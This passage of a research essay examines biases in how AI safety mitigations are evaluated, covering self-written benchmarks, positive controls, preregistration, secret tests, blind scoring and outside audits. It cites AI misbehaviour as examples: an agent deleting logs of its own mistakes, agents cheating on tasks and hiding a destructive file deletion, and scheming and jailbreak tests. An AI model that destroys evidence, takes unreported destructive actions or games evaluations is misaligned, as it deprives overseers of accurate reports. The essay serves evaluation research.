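Independent authors may have little reason to maintain a benchmark once they have published it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Four had never updated theirs and didn't plan to. One of the four had meant to, but lost the incentive because he couldn't find out whether anyone was using it. The fifth sets an expiry date for each of his benchmarks because he expects published prompts to end up in models' training data. If a model has learned to handle those prompts, a mitigation can do little to improve its score, even if the model still fails on new prompts.

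The participants who worked in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The interviews covered only five people, mostly from the interviewers' own network, so the results can't show how common these practices are.

Many benchmarks are also hard to run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from November 2022 to November 2024. The researchers got the code for about 21 to run, but only 12 worked without changes. The usual problems were mismatched software versions and references to files that didn't exist.

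Chu and colleagues worry that people who repair the same benchmark in different ways will get different scores, though they didn't measure how much the scores would differ. Desai and colleagues provide some evidence that small details matter. They reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, an earlier large comparison, and on four of them they ranked the three models in both studies differently than HELM did. The instructions for one of the four, a reasoning test, were to reply with a single word even though 52 of its questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on those questions.

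Popularity isn't a good guide to quality either. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between how often researchers cited a benchmark and how prominent its best-known author was, but no clear relationship between citations and the quality of the code. They assessed the code rather than the questions, so a popular benchmark may still have good questions.

### A failure nobody else has tested for

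A newly discovered kind of failure may have no independent benchmark. Suppose a team notices that its coding agent sometimes deletes logs of its mistakes. The team writes 200 tasks in which this could happen and trains the agent to leave logs alone. Deletions fall from 40% of the tasks to 10%. The closest outside benchmark tests whether agents report honestly on office work, and the agent's score on it doesn't change.

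The AI team is in the same position as the researcher in Slavin and Madden's biology example, whose general science test might miss what pupils learned by repeating famous experiments. If those pupils did as well on the test as everyone else, the researcher could still use it to argue that they had learned about the experiments without falling behind in the rest of science. The AI team could likewise argue that unchanged scores on outside benchmarks of honesty, coding and refusals show that its training did no damage. Both arguments have a weakness, because a test that can't detect a gain may not detect a loss either.

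Slavin and Madden's objection to the Latin test is that somebody still has to show the content is worth learning. That objection is weaker here, since most people would agree that an agent shouldn't destroy evidence of its mistakes. The 200 tasks are more open to doubt, because the team may have thought mainly of situations in which its training helps.

Later tests can settle some of this doubt. Slavin and Madden point out that researchers who teach kindergarten children to hear the sounds in words typically follow them and a comparison group into first and second grade, then test their reading, which all the children have studied by then. An AI team can't wait for its untreated model to catch up, but it can describe the failure publicly so that other people can write tests and develop rival fixes.

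Similarly, researchers who proposed fixes for emergent misalignment could test them on Betley and colleagues' existing questions. A team that discovers a failure and fixes it in the same paper has no existing test to use. Slavin and Madden accept tests tied to a treatment while developers are still improving it, and these may lead to fairer tests later. By that standard, the fall from 40% to 10% would justify further testing, but the team shouldn't yet claim to have solved the problem.

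### What a low score can mean

The agent's unchanged score on the office-work benchmark has three possible explanations. The training might not work outside the team's own tasks. It might work, but on a behaviour the benchmark doesn't cover. Or even a much more honest agent might get the same score on this benchmark, perhaps because the judge misses most false reports.

Researchers can check whether a test is insensitive by including a positive control, an intervention they already know to be effective, and seeing whether the test detects its effect. For example, when a laboratory checks blood samples for a virus, it also checks a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory can't rely on the other negative results.

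The team could use two positive controls. It could make the log files read-only, which stops deletions whether or not any benchmark detects the change. This might be impractical as a mitigation, because agents sometimes need to delete files, but it is an excellent control. The team could also test an agent whose work people have already checked, and which they found reports much more honestly.

| Score with read-only logs | Score of the more honest agent | What the mitigation's unchanged score means |
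|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The benchmark covers log deletion, and the mitigation has little effect on it there |
| Unchanged | Better | The benchmark works but doesn't cover log deletion, so the mitigation may still be effective |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The benchmark is insensitive, so the score is no evidence either way |

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for a safety test in Norwegian. One AI model, the auditor, improvised conversations based on eight scenarios, and another model judged the results. To check the test, the researchers compared ordinary models with copies edited to stop refusing requests. This is a positive control in reverse, since the edit makes a model less safe. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the test separated the two kinds of model well, with an AUC of at least 0.89.

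They also found that a tougher test can be less sensitive. When they used a GPT-5 model as the auditor, even the ordinary models scored so low that the differences between them almost disappeared. Weak judges underrated serious failures. Of the failures that the strongest judge rated serious, the smallest judge model rated 44% as minor or as no failure at all. Scores also varied by chance. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the average of ten by 8.3 points out of 100.

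A positive control should be about as strong as the effect that researchers hope to detect. Suppose a control cuts failures on a 200-item benchmark from 20% to 2%. That would be obvious, but a mitigation that cut them from 20% to 16% could easily go unnoticed. For two independent sets of answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 200) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

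which is almost as large as the improvement. The error is usually smaller when both versions of a model answer the same questions.

The control also has to test the behaviour being judged. Chen and colleagues' Petri audit found a large improvement for prompt injection, which shows that it can detect progress on that behaviour. For deception, even the best mitigations they audited left the harm rating fairly high. Without a rating for a model known to be honest in the same scenarios, it's hard to tell how much of that harm rating is due to weak mitigations and how much the audit would give even an honest model.

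Gautam and colleagues say that passing their checks doesn't prove a test measures safety in real use. For example, a judge that marked any answer containing a refusal as safe, even if the rest was harmful, would still separate models that refuse from copies that don't.

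## Designs that measure or reduce the bias

Education researchers can estimate the advantage of writing one's own test because they have collected results from hundreds of trials. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for alignment research. But many mitigation papers report results on several benchmarks, so researchers could adapt the within-study comparison that Wolf and Harbatkin used for school programmes.

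### A regression across papers

Each row of the data would be one mitigation's result on one benchmark. Researchers would record how much the mitigation reduced failures, whether its authors wrote the benchmark, and whether they tuned the method on it. They would then fit

effect = paper's baseline + b × own + c × tuned + adjustments + error

Here "own" is 1 if the mitigation's authors wrote the benchmark and 0 otherwise, and "tuned" is 1 if they used the benchmark while developing the method. As in Wolf and Harbatkin's analysis, each paper has a separate baseline, so all comparisons are between benchmarks in the same paper. b is the average extra effect on a benchmark the team wrote, and c is the average extra effect on one they tuned on.

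Suppose three papers each report two results:

| Paper | One benchmark | Another benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 (own, tuned) | 0.9 (outside, held out) | 0.6 = b + c |
| B | 0.8 (own, held out) | 0.7 (outside, held out) | 0.1 = b |
| C | 1.3 (outside, tuned) | 0.8 (outside, held out) | 0.5 = c |

Papers B and C show that most of the 0.6 advantage in paper A came from tuning rather than from writing the benchmark. The regression couldn't separate b from c using only papers like A, however many there were. Papers like B are probably rare, because a team that writes a benchmark will usually look at its scores while developing the method.

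The adjustments would account for benchmark differences that tend to go with authorship, such as how many behaviours are tested and whether a judge model does the scoring. If a paper applies its mitigation to several starting models, each model needs a separate baseline.

Recording who wrote a benchmark is fairly easy, although researchers would have to decide whether a benchmark from another team at the same company counts as the team's own. They could do the analysis both ways. Recording whether a mitigation was tuned on the benchmark is harder. Nießl and colleagues point out that readers of a benchmark study can't check when its authors made their choices. Readers also can't check a team's claim that it held a benchmark out. The people who classify the papers should have an "unclear" category and should not see the results, since they may otherwise be quicker to suspect tuning where the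 effect is large.

### Failure rates on a common scale

The regression needs a single measure of effect, and the choice can determine the answer. Suppose a mitigation halves failures on two benchmarks, one of which had many more failures to begin with:

| Measure of effect | Own benchmark, 80% to 40% | Outside benchmark, 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 40 | 10 |
| Closed fraction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
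| Log odds ratio | 1.79 | 0.81 |

The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate. On the authors' own benchmark, they fall from 4 (0.8 / 0.2) to 0.67 (0.4 / 0.6). That is a factor of 6, and its natural logarithm, 1.79, is the log odds ratio. Statisticians like this measure because it has no ceiling, so a benchmark that starts with a 5% failure rate can still show a large effect. Dividing it by 1.65 gives a rough equivalent in standard deviations, which allows comparison with effects in education research. When a model never fails, the odds are zero and the logarithm is undefined, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count.

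In this example, the log odds ratio shows a large advantage for the authors' own benchmark, and the closed fraction shows none. This would happen often in real papers, since authors have a reason to collect prompts on which models fail. It would be sensible to fit the regression on both scales and to trust a gap much more if it appears on both. Researchers could also adjust for the starting failure rate, but that would remove any advantage authors gained by choosing prompts with a high failure rate, so they should publish the estimate with and without the adjustment.

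A gap like the 0.14 SD that Gilbert and Soland found in education would be about 0.23 on the log odds scale. If a mitigation cut failures from 40% to 20% on an outside benchmark, it would cut them from 40% to about 17% on its authors' own. That is a small difference to look for. With 200 prompts per benchmark, the standard error of the difference between two such results is about 0.32. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to authorship, the difference between two benchmarks also varies from paper to paper with an SD of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, researchers would need roughly

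(2.8 × √(0.32² + 0.5²) / 0.23)² ≈ 52 papers

with one result of each kind. The 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance of success at the 5% significance level. Separating authorship from tuning would take more papers.

### Results that authors leave out

The regression can include only the results that authors report, so the more weak outside results they leave out, the smaller the measured bias. Suppose a mitigation has an effect of 1.0 on its authors' own benchmark, and effects of 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 on four outside ones. The outside results average 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. If the authors report only the two best outside results, the outside average rises to 0.8 and the gap falls to 0.2.

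Selective reporting can also push the estimate up. A team might try three scoring rules on its own benchmark and publish only the most favorable result. The estimated effect of writing the benchmark would then include an advantage that came from selective reporting. Papers that use only their authors' own benchmark can't contribute to b, although their results may be the most inflated.

A partial solution is to re-run published mitigations on a fixed list of benchmarks and report every result. This would take much more work than collecting figures from papers, and it would work only for mitigations whose authors have released the model or the training data. Authors who expect their method to do well when re-tested may be more willing to release these, so the estimate of the bias could still be too low.

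### Plans and predictions fixed in advance

The easiest way to prevent some of these problems in a new study is to write down the outcome measure, the analysis and the expected results before seeing any data. Researchers call this preregistration when they file the plan with a registry or otherwise fix it in advance.

Before each analysis in their November 2026 audit of six safety benchmarks, Barrios and Barrios froze the scripts they would use and a specification of the question, the data, the metrics and the rule for interpreting the result. Each script stopped if its output file already existed, so nobody could change the code and quietly replace a result. They then checked all their predictions and listed 30 that had failed.

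Some of the failed predictions were unfavorable to the researchers' own methods. Barrios and Barrios proposed combining two small models to judge danger, and predicted that the pair would beat a particular larger model by at least 0.010 in AUC. The pair scored 0.011 lower, although the uncertainty was large enough that it might really be slightly better. They also predicted that neither of two Claude models would beat their image-size rule by more than 2 percentage points, but Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by 6.1. Authors without written predictions could have left out the first comparison or presented the second result as expected.

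Their study was mainly an audit of benchmarks, so it demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show how much freezing a plan would shrink the reported effect of a mitigation. A team can also freeze a plan that favours its method, because after six months of work its members know which prompts the method handles well and can choose those. Readers also have to trust the team about when it froze the plan, unless it deposits a copy with somebody else.

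The main drawbacks of fixing a plan in advance are the time it takes and some loss of flexibility. A team can still change its plan for a good reason if it discloses the change. Barrios and Barrios altered two files after freezing them and explained why.

### Equal effort on every method

Fixing a plan in advance doesn't help if the team spends three months on its own method and an afternoon on the method it wants to beat. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for comparing methods that sort data into groups, and most of them apply equally well to mitigations. Authors should include the strongest known competitors, give every method the same prior information, and spend equal time implementing, debugging and tuning each one.

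Equal tuning also cancels some of the luck. In the earlier example, the best of 20 useless versions of a mitigation appeared to reduce failures by about 5 percentage points. If the team tries 20 versions of its own method and only one of an older method, its own method gets that 5-point advantage. If it tries 20 versions of each, both get about the same benefit, so the comparison between them is fair on average, though both will still look too good compared with the untreated model.

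To measure that remaining luck, the team could tune a sham mitigation, such as further training on ordinary text unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. If the best of 20 sham versions cuts failures by 4 points, then a 6-point improvement from the real method is much less impressive. This would be expensive because it takes another 20 training runs, but a team working on small models could afford it.

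Equalizing skill is harder, since researchers know their own method best. They can at least hide the methods' names from whoever decides which surprising results to check for bugs.

### Fuller reporting

Running an extra benchmark usually costs far less than training a model, so a team that writes its own benchmark can nearly always report results on outside ones too. Readers can then see how far the improvement extends. But they learn much less if the team ran eight outside benchmarks and reported only three. The paper should list every benchmark the team ran, why the team chose it, and whether the team tuned on it.

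Van Mechelen and colleagues accept that researchers who propose a new method will want to show data on which it is useful. They ask researchers to say so openly, including when they chose the data because the results were favourable. They also recommend including cases in which the method doesn't work. For a mitigation against flattery, these might be conversations in which the user never states an opinion but clearly hopes for a particular answer. Other teams would learn more about the method from a failure there than from another success on the original prompts.

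Teams can also publish the result for every prompt, not just the overall failure rate. Other researchers could then use Halpin and Gilbert's test to look for outlying prompts, recalculate the effect with a different metric, or have another judge score the answers. These checks would still miss a bias that affected every prompt equally.

Publishing individual results takes little effort, but the prompts and answers are riskier to publish. Some contain dangerous information, and developers may train future models on the rest, deliberately or not. A team could publish each result under a code number and give the text only to researchers who ask for it. Outsiders could still search for outliers, though they would need the text to understand them.

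### Secret tests

A team can't keep a test secret from itself, so a second party has to hold it. The holder writes the questions, runs the model with and without the mitigation, and returns only the scores. If the holder has no stake in the mitigation, this addresses bias from the choice of questions and from most kinds of fitting to the test. The holder also has to limit the number of attempts, so that teams can't use the scores to tune the mitigation to the test.

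*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify how much such precautions help. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, covers 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce those risks. For example, it gives a severity of 0.8 out of 1 to the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access makes the problem 70% less likely, so a benchmark that restricts access earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

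One paper scored 26 benchmarks partly on longevity, or how well each should keep its value over time. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that withholds its judge model, got 75 out of 100, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, got 52. No other benchmark got more than 28, and the public version of ARC-AGI got 9.

AILuminate has a good reason to hide its judge. A company with a copy could run it on each of its model's answers and block any the judge marked as unsafe. The model would then get a perfect score even if the judge was often wrong.

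BenchRisk's scores aren't strong evidence that secrecy works, because McGregor and colleagues award points for secrecy on the assumption that it works. They also looked at how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks. Scores on the private ARC-AGI test rose unusually slowly between 2019 and mid-2024, before newer models overtook it, but McGregor and colleagues say that seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions from. BenchRisk is also partly a test of its authors' own work. AILuminate, which got the highest overall score, shares an author with BenchRisk, but so does BBQ, which got zero for longevity.

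The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions. Desai and colleagues found the faulty instructions in a reasoning test only because they could see the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that private benchmarks give their owners sole control over access, updates and scoring. It proposes PeerBench, a system that would keep questions secret while they were in use, then retire and publish them.

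PeerBench would also have test writers publish a hash of each test before any model takes it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. When the writers later release the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results. This check doesn't show that the questions were good, and a poor test could affect many decisions before its owners retired it.

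The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, puts some of these ideas into practice. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the questions private, test new models as they come out and publish every result. Some of the attacks come from public competitions, so they don't depend entirely on what Gray Swan's staff can think of. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

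A promise to publish everything prevents a developer from reporting only its best scores. But the tracker compares finished models, which differ in many ways, so it can't show which mitigation made GPT-6.2 Astra cheat less. To show that, a developer would have to submit the same model with and without the mitigation. And if Gray Swan ever used the tracker to evaluate its own mitigation, only people with a stake in the result would know the questions.

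### Blind scoring

In a blind study, the person or model marking the answers isn't told which came from the treated model. Barrios and Barrios did this when they compared two models' advice about pictures of safe and dangerous scenes. Three judge models were given only the user's request and the answer, in shuffled batches that mixed the two models' answers. Each judge decided whether each answer contained a warning.

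The judges disagreed. GPT-6.1 Sol found a warning in 48.8% of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26.2%. Judges can disagree like this even with blinding, so a team could still choose the one that gave the most convenient result. To avoid this, the team should name the judge in its frozen plan, or use several judges and take the majority verdict.

To check the judges' majority verdict, Barrios and Barrios had two people label 100 of the answers under similar conditions. The two people agreed on 98.9% of the answers they both labelled, and each agreed with the majority verdict about 95% of the time. The researchers had discarded an earlier file of labels because it was an exact copy of another.

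Blind scoring takes little effort, and there is little reason not to do it. But a mitigation often changes a model's style, so a judge may recognize the treated model from its first sentence. A judge can also favour one style of answer without knowing where it came from, as happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) published results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside those for four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic published the corresponding results from its tests. If companies' tests favour their own models, OpenAI's models should do relatively better on OpenAI's tests, and Claude models on Anthropic's.

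| Test | Result | What could have tilted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: users pressing a model to break its instructions | Claude slightly ahead of o3 | The prompts came from attacks on OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | The automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude's answers |
| OpenAI: scheming | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI wrote most of the scenarios to catch its own smaller models |
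| OpenAI: factual questions | o3 gave more correct answers and more false ones, while Claude often declined | Whether declining counts as a failure |
| Anthropic: simulated misuse and other bad behaviour | o3 ahead of Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI's other models behind Claude on misuse | Claude models did much of the scoring |

The last row comes from an online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The summary doesn't give enough figures to calculate a two-by-two contrast, and the companies measured different things anyway. But the results don't follow the expected pattern, since Claude did best on one of OpenAI's tests and o3 beat Claude Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures. VentureBeat also reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models.

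The tests may still have been biased. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, people searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to every model. A different model might have weaknesses nobody had looked for. Wohnig and colleagues describe the same problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of knowledge whose organizers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong. Those five will look worse than a new model of equal ability.

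The grading had the opposite effect. In one jailbreak, a landlord who dislikes families and disabled people asks what to tell prospective tenants. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 both listed lawful ways to choose tenants, but the grader passed only Sonnet 4, which had first said that it wouldn't give advice on discrimination. After reading many such answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models came from grading errors. Hiding the models' names from the grader would not have helped, because the problem was how the grader treated tactful answers.

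OpenAI's choice of questions probably hurt its own models, while its grader probably helped them. If two such biases cancel out, the result looks fair even though both the questions and the scoring were biased.

Each company also knew its own models better than the other's. OpenAI's models accept instructions from developers through a separate channel that Claude lacked, and OpenAI didn't use that channel in the comparison, to make it more equal. With the channel, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 improved to above 0.75 on a test in which users try to get a maths tutor to give away the answer. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

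The exchange is weak evidence about papers that introduce mitigations. A company writes internal tests to find faults in its models before customers do, so it has less reason to want a flattering result than researchers testing their own mitigation.

A crossed evaluation of mitigations would use the same arrangement, but each team would hand over its model both with and without the mitigation. Each team should set up its own method, so that a rival's inexperience with it doesn't put the method at a disadvantage. Before they begin, both teams should agree to publish every result. OpenAI found its side of the exchange fairly easy to run, but it is difficult to find a rival who is working on the same failure and willing to risk an embarrassing result.

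### Shared challenges and outside audits

A shared challenge does not require pairs of willing rivals. An organizer defines the failure, supplies a starting model and invites teams to submit mitigations, then ranks them on a hidden test. No entrant writes the questions, and every entrant has a reason to tune its own method well. The lie-detection contest of July 2026 worked roughly like this. The final test must differ from the public leaderboard, as EleutherAI's 290 versions show.

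Challenges take months to organize and need enough entrants to be worthwhile. They also focus every entrant on one definition of the problem. If the organizers overlook an important kind of deception, a mitigation that prevents it gets no credit for doing so, and all the teams may tune their methods to a test that leaves it out.

Developers can't easily prepare a model for the exact questions in an open-ended audit, because the auditors improvise, follow up anything suspicious and change their approach when a line of questioning goes nowhere. This holds at least until developers start training on audit results, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. But two groups of auditors may find different things, and a small change in the model can be hard to distinguish from a change in how persistent the auditors were. Audits are therefore better at finding failures that a benchmark missed than at measuring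 whether a mitigation cut failures by 20% or 30%. To measure a mitigation's effect, auditors should examine the treated and untreated models in random order, without knowing which is which.

The auditors also need access to the models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

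People in this position could check things that no outsider can learn from a paper, such as how many versions of a mitigation the company trained, which benchmarks it used to choose between them, and which results it left out. This information would be more useful for estimating the bias than another set of test scores. Whether they can get it depends on the agreements, which might cover a finished model but not its development. A company could reasonably regard a list of failed training methods as confidential.

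Redactions and delays also matter more for some findings than others. If evaluators find that a mitigation works half as well as the company said but their report appears six months later, the model may no longer be in use. A company could reduce this worry by agreeing in advance that evaluators can always publish effect sizes, the number of versions tried and the list of tests.

In the table below, "partly" means that a design reduces a source of bias or makes it visible. The entries are for designs that the team or organizer carries out properly.

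| Design | Favourable questions | Fitting to the test | Unequal effort on rival methods | Biased scoring | Selective reporting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen plan and predictions | Partly | No, unless it freezes the method too | No | Partly | Mostly | Time and flexibility |
| Equal tuning of all methods | No | Partly | Mostly | No | No | More training runs |
| Own and outside benchmarks side by side | Partly | Partly, if some are held out | No | Partly, if the scoring differs | Partly | A few extra test runs |
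| Results for every prompt | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Risk of leaking the prompts |
| Crossed evaluation | Mostly, on average across teams | Partly | Mostly, if teams set up their own methods | Partly | Mostly, if teams agree to publish everything | Finding a willing rival |
| Secret test held by outsiders | Mostly | Mostly, if attempts are few | No | Mostly | Partly | Nobody else can check the questions |
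| Blind scoring | No | No | No | Partly | No | Very little |
| Shared challenge with a hidden final test | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Months of organization |
| Open-ended outside audit | Mostly | Mostly, until developers train on it | No | Partly | Depends on the right to publish | Skilled staff and access |
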